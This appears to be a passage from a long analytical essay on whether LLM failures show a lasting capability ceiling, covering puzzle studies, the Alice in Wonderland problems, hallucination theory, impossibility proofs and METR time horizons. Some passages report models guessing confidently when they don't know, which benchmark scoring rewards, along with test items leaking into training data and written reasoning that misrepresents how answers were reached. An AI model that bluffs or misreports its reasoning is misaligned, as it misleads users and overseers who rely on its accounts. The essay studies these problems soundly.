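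The other objection is that some answers are too long for the test's limit. An LLM writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and each Hanoi move takes about ten of them. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 the Apple team allowed. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the results for more than 12 disks. But accuracy had already collapsed at around eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens for the final list of moves. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop. In a separate attempt to repeat the test, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

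Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models went wrong long before the end. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Such an early wrong move is hard to explain if the models were merely leaving their lists unfinished, though a model that tries to skip ahead could also make one.

A small, steady error rate could also look like a collapse, but it doesn't fit the results very well. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve about 73% of five-disk puzzles but only 8% of eight-disk puzzles, with no change in its ability. In Communications of the ACM, Marcus reads the Apple charts as showing that Claude solved a little under 80% of seven-disk puzzles and practically none with eight. At a steady error rate, a model that solved 80% with seven disks would solve about 64% with eight. Something other than the number of moves must have changed,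 possibly the model's ability to keep track of the disks or its tendency to write out every move.

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics suggested that the models already knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi, so including it in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the less familiar Checker Jumping and got much the same result. The models' difficulty thus seems to lie at least partly in carrying out a long procedure rather than finding one.

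Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they were right most of the time, in under 5,000 tokens. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compare his objection to a student's complaint about having to do an integral by hand when software could do it. Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different abilities. The Apple results suggest that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long procedures by writing out every step, but with access to a computer they might still have solved problems that need them by writing and running a program.

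River Crossing provides better evidence for the critics than the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five-disk Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11, usually after about four correct moves. Neither the token limit nor an accumulation of slips can explain such an early error. River Crossing offers more choices at each step, but Shojaee and colleagues think the main reason may be that larger versions of it are rare on the web. This is a guess, because they could not see the training data. If they are right, the models' success depended heavily on how familiar a puzzle was, which is what Marcus and Sotala would predict.

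### People fail too

Many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Marcus calls this a weakness in the Apple paper's argument. If people who can reason fail a test, failing it can't show that a model can't reason.

He has two answers. One is that we invented calculators and computers precisely because people make such mistakes, and that he wants AGI to combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. An AGI that forgets to carry the one "just because sometimes humans do" would be no use to him. That is a sensible requirement, particularly for a machine that runs a power grid. But it changes the subject from what LLMs can do to what we should demand of them, and a system can fall short of that demand without having reached a ceiling.

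His other answer, which bears more directly on competence, is that people often fail because they run out of memory, while LLMs have gigabytes of it. A model can also reread everything it has written, which a person working in their head can't do. But a person solving the puzzle normally has real disks that show the current position. Firestone's approach would equalise the conditions, for example by having people type all 255 moves without disks or a drawing. If most of them also went wrong at around move 40, the models' failures would be weak evidence of a shortcoming specific to LLMs.

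Iman Mirzadeh, who worked on both Apple studies, told Marcus that they were not arguing that people have no limits. He pointed to the experiment in which the models were given the solution method, and said that their written reasoning was "not logical and intelligent". This is a better argument than the error rate alone, because it concerns how the models fail. But a person who loses track of a long procedure usually still understands it, and the same could be true of a model that loses its place in a list of moves but can write a correct program for the puzzle, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter either.

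Comparing models with people can also make model errors seem more excusable than they are. In the car wash survey, more than a quarter of respondents chose to walk, but some of them may have misread the question or not cared about the answer. A model's error is weak evidence against it if careful people make the same error, but if only hurried or careless people do, that doesn't explain why a model with plenty of time would.

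### The Alice in Wonderland problems

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, avoided long answers and added clauses. In their basic problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They used four pairs of small numbers, several wordings of the instructions and at least 30 attempts for each combination. Changing the numbers, unlike adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, does not make the problem longer or harder.

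The best models were right only about half the time on average (59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4). Most of the others averaged below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer. Accuracy also varied widely between versions of the question. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. A critic and a proponent who each tried only one of these versions could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4 can solve the problem.

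To find out whether something incidental was causing the failures, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the same opening sentence and changed the question:

- "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" requires an understanding of family relations but no arithmetic.
- "How many siblings does Alice have?" requires adding the two numbers.
- "How many girls are there in total?" requires counting Alice as a girl, and has the same answer as the original question.

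Models that had almost always failed the original did well on all three, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. So the models could read the sentence, handle the family relations, do the sum and count Alice as a girl. They couldn't reliably put these steps together and see the family from the brother's side. These results make a fault in the test much less likely. The other two studies have no control this direct.

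The study also gives a good example of a model passing a test without having the ability being tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the problem became public, was almost always right on it and on a version with Bob in place of Alice. It did badly on a closely related version that mentions both Alice and Bob, which was not yet public when the model came out. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's training data had included the original problem. They couldn't check this, but they produced the same pattern by training a small Llama model on examples of the original. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that problem, but it still failed the one with both names.

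They then tested reasoning models on a version about friends, which states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The table compares the results with scores on MATH-500, a benchmark of much harder mathematics problems. The two "distilled" models are smaller models trained on the written reasoning of a DeepSeek reasoning model.

| Model | MATH-500, % correct | Friends problem, % correct |
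|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 94.5 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 94.3 | 0.3 |

These models still failed often, and their scores still depended heavily on which numbers the question contained. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview did much better. They averaged above 70% across the friends problem and two harder ones, and their scores varied little, though Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that OpenAI had trained them on similar questions. But on one of the harder problems, about overlapping circles of colleagues, even o1-preview's score ranged from below 60% to above 80% when a single number changed.

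The failures were real, but comparing the two kinds of model doesn't give good evidence of a fixed limit on what models can do. On the same three problems, the largest ordinary LLMs averaged below 20%, while most of the larger reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%. DeepSeek made R1 by training its ordinary model V3 further, without changing the network's basic design. Much of the weakness therefore came from how developers had trained the models rather than from their design. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that the problems are all rather similar, and their study includes none of the models that critics and proponents were arguing about in 2026.

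### What a failure study has to report

Before anyone uses a failure as evidence for a ceiling, the study behind it should report several things that at least one of these studies left out or got wrong at first:

- whether people have checked that every question has a solution and only one sensible reading
- how the model does on control questions that require the same steps separately
- how many attempts it made, with statistics that treat versions of one problem as related
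- where each answer first goes wrong, so that readers can tell a wrong step from an unfinished answer
- whether the failure remains when the model can answer in another form, such as a program
- how people do under similar conditions
- the exact version of each model and its settings

The last item matters, because some models' scores differed from Apple's by more than 20 points when Długosz and colleagues re-ran the templates. They suspect that the companies had since changed the models or that small details of the prompts differed.

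A study that reports all of this can show that certain models lacked an ability on a certain date. To learn whether there is a ceiling, researchers also have to repeat the study on later generations of models, with new questions of the same type. The Alice problems suit this because a researcher can invent a new family or circle of friends in minutes and include new control questions. If 2026 models still go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when only the numbers change, that would be much better evidence of a lasting weakness than another list of wrong answers.

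## Does the way models work give reason to expect a failure to last?

Someone who knows why an error happens can predict when it should go away, which they can't do from a record of repeated failures. The error should last until developers remove its cause or find a way around it. Whether they can do either while still building LLMs matters much more than how many generations the error has survived.

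### Letter counting

LLMs became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and researchers understand the cause unusually well. Before text reaches a model, a program cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each token with a number. "Strawberry" may become "str", "aw" and "berry", in which case the model receives three numbers instead of letters. To count the r's, it must have learned that the first token contains one, the second none and the third two, and people rarely write such facts down.

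In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. It answered two or three every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant did about as badly, with some answers as high as seven. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counted reliably because it spelled the word out and then checked each letter.

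R1 also receives text as tokens, so the error went away even though its cause remained. Developers could remove the cause by giving models single characters, but every text would be several times longer and take more computation to process. A model with access to a computer can also write a one-line program to do the counting.

Because of tokenisation, letter-counting errors should last in models that answer at once and mostly disappear in models that spell the word out or use a program. Letter counting may have got worse between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in the comparison in Section 4 because the newer model spelled words out less often. A chatbot that miscounts letters in 2026 is making a real error, but that error gives little reason to expect failures in tasks that don't depend on spelling.

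### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers offer one explanation for how such errors arise and another for why they persist.

The first explanation concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random. Anyone can use a base model to sort the pile, by accepting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

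error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

where the error rate is how often the model's own statements are false, and V is the number of valid answers. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and training on text prediction tends to make it small. A base model that sorts 10% of the pile wrongly should therefore produce falsehoods nearly 20% of the time or more.

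A model that can't tell the right birthday from the 364 wrong ones gives them all similar probabilities, so it will probably choose a wrong one. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, which is why base models rarely misspell words, but nothing about a person's name predicts a birthday. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text is a good estimate of how often a question will concern a fact the model has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

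This bound holds even if the training text contains no errors, but it doesn't make hallucination inevitable in the models people use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover, say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Further training can move an LLM closer to this behavior, but it makes the model less well calibrated, as the theorem defines calibration.

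Their second explanation is that developers mostly reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes answers "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but almost three times as many wrong ones.

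A later version of the research, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this explanation on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also the share of right answers, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini. A company that cares about its accuracy ranking would therefore have a reason not to use the method. When the questions stated how wrong answers would be scored, the same approach improved all four models' scores.

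One result suggests that developers would probably have to change what they reward in training as well as how they grade the finished model. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost three or nine, all four models, answering normally, scored below zero, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time. They had been given the penalty and still guessed far too often. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which benefits from the conclusion that hallucination is not "an inherent LLM deficiency", but anyone can check the proofs and repeat the experiment.

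Error rates have fallen quickly since then, at least in the best models. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, as a share of all the questions it fails to get right. In its *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the lowest rate was 26%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times as high. The lowest rate the company reported had fallen to 17% by spring 2026, and in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) it was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The company had removed questions that had become too easy, so the 4% figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but that change is unlikely to explain a fall from over 75% to 4% between two Google models.

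The table shows how differently models can behave when they don't know an answer. The last two rows are calculations from Artificial Analysis's published scores, and the percentages are rounded.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | No full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
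| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 knew more than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. If hallucination came mainly from a ceiling that all LLMs share, two leading models released within a few months of each other shouldn't differ so much. Developers' choices seem to matter more, and those choices don't always reduce errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Hallucination may well persist for years because users and benchmarks reward models that always answer, but its persistence would then be weak evidence of a ceiling.

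### Failure outside the training data

Marcus proposes a more general cause. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within their training distribution, the range of examples they learned from, and tend to fail outside it. In Communications of the ACM, he traces the argument to his experiments with simple ancestors of LLMs, which failed at easy mathematical and sentence-prediction tasks when tested on examples outside that range. In a 1999 study, he also found that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time couldn't.

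Suppose a simple network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. It can get every training example right by always writing 0 at the end, but it will then copy every odd number wrongly. Nothing in its training favours "copy the last digit" over "write 0". A person would assume the first rule, and Marcus thinks a machine needs something built in to do the same.

Even if Marcus is right that neural networks generalize poorly outside their training distribution, this weakness matters less for LLMs. Their training data includes a large share of everything people have written, which leaves far fewer tasks outside the distribution than in 1998. A weakness that once stopped a network from copying odd numbers might now affect only unusual requests, though it would still be a problem for anyone who wants AI to do something new.

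Ruthenis gives a more specific version in *A Bear Case*. He thinks that LLMs solve problems by matching them to templates, which are stored solutions from the training data that also work for very similar problems. An LLM may therefore be excellent at one task and bad at a nearly identical one, even though any person who can do the first can do the second. On this view, newer models just have more templates, and they should still lose track of what they are doing in long projects, because describing a project in terms of the templates the model started with gets more complicated as the project goes on.

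The template account is hard to test because outsiders don't know which solutions the training data contains. Ruthenis says that people overestimate how well LLMs generalise because they have a poor grasp of what the data contains. He may be right, but someone could explain any success by assuming that the data included a suitable template. To be useful, the account has to make predictions, for example that success depends more on how familiar a problem is than on how hard it is. The models of 2024 and 2025 often fit this prediction, as when they failed the easy Alice in Wonderland problems but did well on much harder mathematics.

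Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, applies a similar idea to reasoning models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he says they perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. When his laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did just as well on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. These experiments are good evidence that a model's written steps can misrepresent how it gets its answer, but weaker evidence that it retrieves the answer, because it could also be reasoning in a way that its text doesn't show.

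The best evidence against the strong version of both accounts comes from 2026. In May, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a single attempt. Because the problem was open, no training text can have contained the finished proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model did not use a proof checker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model later scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This successor to Chollet's earlier puzzles puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without telling it the rules.

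A defender of the template account can plausibly reply that a new proof may combine many familiar steps, and that developers may have trained their models on similar games. But a template that works for a game the model has never seen must be something like "try things, guess the rule and test the guess". If templates can be that general, the account no longer explains why LLMs should fail at new tasks.

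Bubeck also said that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have the problem Apple reported, which he blamed on a quirk in how older models were trained. He works for the company that makes them, and he said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results. Until outsiders do, it is hard to tell how much of the weakness remains. LLMs probably still do better on familiar tasks than on equally difficult unfamiliar ones, as people do. Marcus would narrow this gap by adding symbolic software, while developers have mostly used broader training and reinforcement learning. "Weak generalisation" describes the failures more than it explains them, so it is much less useful than tokenisation for predicting when they will end.

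### Models that don't learn on the job

An LLM's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed once a company releases it. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can take the correction into account for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is still in its context window, the text it can consider at once. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so the model may make the same mistake again, which limits its usefulness even if it is otherwise capable.

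A model can keep repeating an error because its weights are fixed, but that doesn't explain why its successors make the same error, since each generation has new weights and developers can include users' corrections in its training. The inability to learn lastingly from experience does persist across generations. A direct remedy would be continual learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights while people use it. One difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, where new learning overwrites old knowledge.

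So far, companies have mostly worked around the problem by giving models better notes. When a long session fills the context window, an agent usually replaces the earlier text with a summary. OpenAI says each summary can lose details such as why an attempted fix failed. In its coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier text for anything the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default within weeks.

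Notes work well for anything that someone can put into words, like a customer's preferences or the reason for a design decision, but they may not be able to replace the gradual improvement people get from practice. Artificial Analysis (2026) has started to test something close to this with a simulated humanoid robot. A model practises each household or industrial task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten scenes with different rooms and lighting. If models improve a lot between practice and test, fixed weights are a smaller obstacle than many critics assume. If models barely improve, the argument for continual learning becomes much stronger, although a system that learned continually might still be an LLM.

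### Proofs that errors are inevitable

Some researchers go further and try to prove that certain failures are permanent. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents hallucination as one of five limits that larger models can't overcome, and derives it from results about what computers can compute and what finite systems can store.

Their first theorem uses diagonalisation, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor's proof that some infinities are larger than others. They list all the models and all possible questions, then define the true answer to question 1 as the opposite of model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as the opposite of model 2's answer, and so on. The table shows this for three models, with the relevant answers in bold.

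| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| "True" answer | no | no | yes |

Every model is now wrong at least once, and the same procedure works for an infinitely long list. But the "truth" in the last row doesn't depend on facts about the world. If question 1 is whether Paris is the capital of France and model 1 correctly answers yes, the construction makes "no" the true answer. The theorem shows that for any such list of models, some conceivable set of answers would make every model wrong at least once, but not that any of them must be wrong about real capitals, birthdays or medicines. Mohsin and colleagues also show that a computer could work out the constructed answers, so some program that isn't on the list would get every question right.

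The second theorem extends this result to infinitely many errors per model, but the printed proof contains a slip. It matches question *k* with model *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so each model again gets only one guaranteed error. An easy repair is to take the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that each one comes up infinitely often. Even with this repair, the theorem has the same limitation as the first, because the truth is still defined as whatever contradicts the models.

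The third theorem concerns a real question, whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. An LLM must get infinitely many cases wrong, because if it got only finitely many wrong, someone could add a list of corrections and have the program that Turing proved impossible. This proof applies only if the LLM has to answer yes or no. A model that may also say "I don't know" can avoid all errors by running the program for an hour, reporting that it stops if it does, and otherwise declining to answer, though this would leave many questions unanswered.

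The remaining results are about memory. A finite model can't store an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern, and it needs a great many examples to learn even a limited number. This part of the argument is closest to everyday errors. Mohsin and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 was right more than 90% of the time about very popular subjects and less than 40% of the time about obscure ones. But their formula for the number of examples looks too pessimistic. If *m* facts are equally common, roughly *m* × ln(*m*/δ) random examples are enough to see every fact with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of missing one. A learner that remembers what it has seen then makes no errors, yet their formula requires ever more examples as the permitted error rate shrinks.

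The paper also calls more ordinary limits "fundamental". One lemma shows that a model learns little about links between distant parts of a long text if such links are rare in its training data. Mohsin and colleagues report that a version of Llama 3.1 built for 128,000 tokens could effectively use only about 64,000. Developers can change this by training on more long documents, so the limit comes from a particular training mix.

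### Do the theorems apply to people and tools?

People can't store unlimited facts either, and nobody has a method for deciding whether any given program will stop. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, the first theorem also applies to people, because their answers can be added to the list of models' answers. These theorems therefore can't show that LLMs have a ceiling below human ability. They also don't favour the hybrids of neural networks and symbolic software that Marcus recommends. Mohsin and colleagues stress that their results hold for any architecture, and these hybrids are still computable systems with finite memory.

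For the same reason, tools don't fully solve the problem. An LLM with a search engine is one larger system, and someone could construct a "truth" that this system would also get wrong. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that search and similar methods can reduce hallucination but can't eliminate it everywhere, and that a second LLM used to catch the first one's errors will make errors of its own.

Tools can prevent particular kinds of error. A calculator removes most arithmetic errors, and a model with access to a database doesn't need to memorise the birthdays recorded in it. Checking software can go further where answers can be verified. A system that releases only proofs accepted by a sound checker will never release an invalid one, though it will sometimes release nothing. Search helps much less when nobody has recorded the answer. Kalai and colleagues add that rewarding only right answers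 still encourages a model to guess when its search fails.

### Errors that never reach zero can still become rare

A proof that errors can't reach zero doesn't show how rare they can become. Suppose a model is wrong only on questions number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. It makes infinitely many errors, but only six in the first million questions. None of the first three theorems gives an error frequency. Kalai's bound gives one, such as 20% for birthdays, but only for base models.

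How low the error rate must be depends on the job. A writer who wants ten ideas for a title can tolerate three bad ones. An agent that has to complete a thousand-step job without an error 99% of the time needs an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps, and a million-step job would require one in 100 million. If models could never get below one of these error rates, that would matter a great deal in practice. But to show this, someone would have to prove that there is a minimum error rate for ordinary tasks, even when the model can decline, look things up and have its work checked.

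Checking an agent's work can catch many of its errors. If an agent errs once in a thousand steps and a check catches 99 of every 100 errors, only one error in 100,000 steps gets through. This works only if the check can catch the kinds of errors the agent tends to make, and a second LLM with similar training might well miss them. A calculator or a test program is less likely to miss the same errors. Programmers can often write such a test in minutes, but a lawyer has no comparable way to test whether a contract will hold up in ten years.

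## Can the same failures continue while progress is fast?

A system's most impressive results can improve quickly while it keeps failing at ordinary tasks. METR's time horizon helps show how, because it combines task length with a success rate.

### What a time horizon measures

METR times skilled professionals on self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

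A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, and agents are usually several times faster. An agent with that horizon may also be much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A critic could pick a task it always failed and show the same failure on demand.

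*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's newest estimates, published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably the 50% horizon, METR's headline measure. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on METR's older set of tasks reached 4 hours in early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The ratio between the two figures means little because they come from different models and tasks.

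These numbers are rough. METR warned that its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had raised recent 50% horizons, and the correction lowered some of them by up to 20%.

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't necessarily represent equal amounts of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with task length. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models of 2026 are well past 30 minutes, so their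 recent doublings probably took more improvement than doublings between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Ord's half-life

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation of METR's early results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. One reason to expect this, set out in the version that Forethought published, is that a task consists of many steps and an agent can fail at any of them. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

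success(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *t* = *T* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*T*. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of about *T*/69.

| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 5 hours | 1 hour 37 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 40 hours | 12 hours 53 minutes | 35 minutes |

All three horizons grow by the same factor, so an agent can improve fortyfold and still be reliable only on tasks that take a person half an hour.

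Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is four hours and doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. If a user keeps giving the latest version the same four-hour job, the failure rate will fall from 50% to 7% in a year. If the user always picks a job as long as the current 50% horizon, the failure rate will stay at 50% however long the growth continues. People tend to try more ambitious jobs once the old ones work, so a user can truthfully report that agents fail as often as ever while their horizon grows tenfold a year.

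Even on the unchanged four-hour job, the agent would need about 22 months to reach a 99% success rate. After one year, a critic who tried the job 20 times would still have a 75% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a single bad answer out of 20 counts as survival, the probability that an error survives when there is no ceiling, which is the most disputed number in Section 3, can be high even when progress is very fast.

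### How well the model fits

Ord's model soon failed to match METR's measurements of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Its 50% horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, so Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR had little data on long tasks, and its upper estimate for the 50% horizon was over 20 hours, so some of the mismatch could be noise.

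In February 2026 Ord accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, *k*, to the model:

success(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If it is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

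| Length of task | Original model | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The declining risk may arise partly because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results suggest. If some long tasks suit an agent well, it will complete more long tasks than it would if the risk were constant.

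Ord's main conclusion still holds after the correction. The value of *k* has barely changed over the years, and newer models have improved because the risk of failure is lower throughout a task. Horizons at every success rate should therefore still grow together. METR expects the same, since its 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

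The correction does make very reliable work look further away. With *k* at 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes, compared with 35 minutes in the original model. Agents would take about three years to reach 99% on the four-hour job. But the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. The data aren't enough to tell which is right, so nobody knows this horizon to within a factor of ten, though it is probably the most important number for an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

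### Reliability at work

An average success rate also doesn't measure how predictable an agent is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates three kinds of consistency: whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, whether they take similar steps, and whether they cost similar amounts. An agent that approves a refund on one run and denies it on the next has inconsistent outcomes, even if its average success rate is good.

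OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed tasks from the company's own research without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is fast progress for seven months, but the agents still failed at most of these tasks in October, so a researcher who complained about this in March could have made the same complaint then.

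Ord's formula can turn these percentages into a growth rate. With a constant risk of failure, they imply that the 50% horizon doubles about every seven and a half months, much slower than METR's 3.6 months. With *k* at 0.6, they imply that it doubles about every four and a half months. So the choice of curve affects both how reliable agents seem and how fast they seem to be improving.

The averages also cover very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If staff gave the agents harder tasks, the percentages understate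 the improvement.

GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work in METR's tests, yet OpenAI's agents fail at most jobs of a few hours. One reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Another is that METR times people who are new to the material, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Naam thinks these reasons don't fully explain the difference. He estimates that agents are 80% reliable on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in their favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Even after a tenfold allowance for expertise, a gap of three to four times remains, and he finds that the gap has been growing since June.

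Outside tests of real work support Naam's claim about the level of AI capability, though they can't confirm his growth rate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its own capabilities index.

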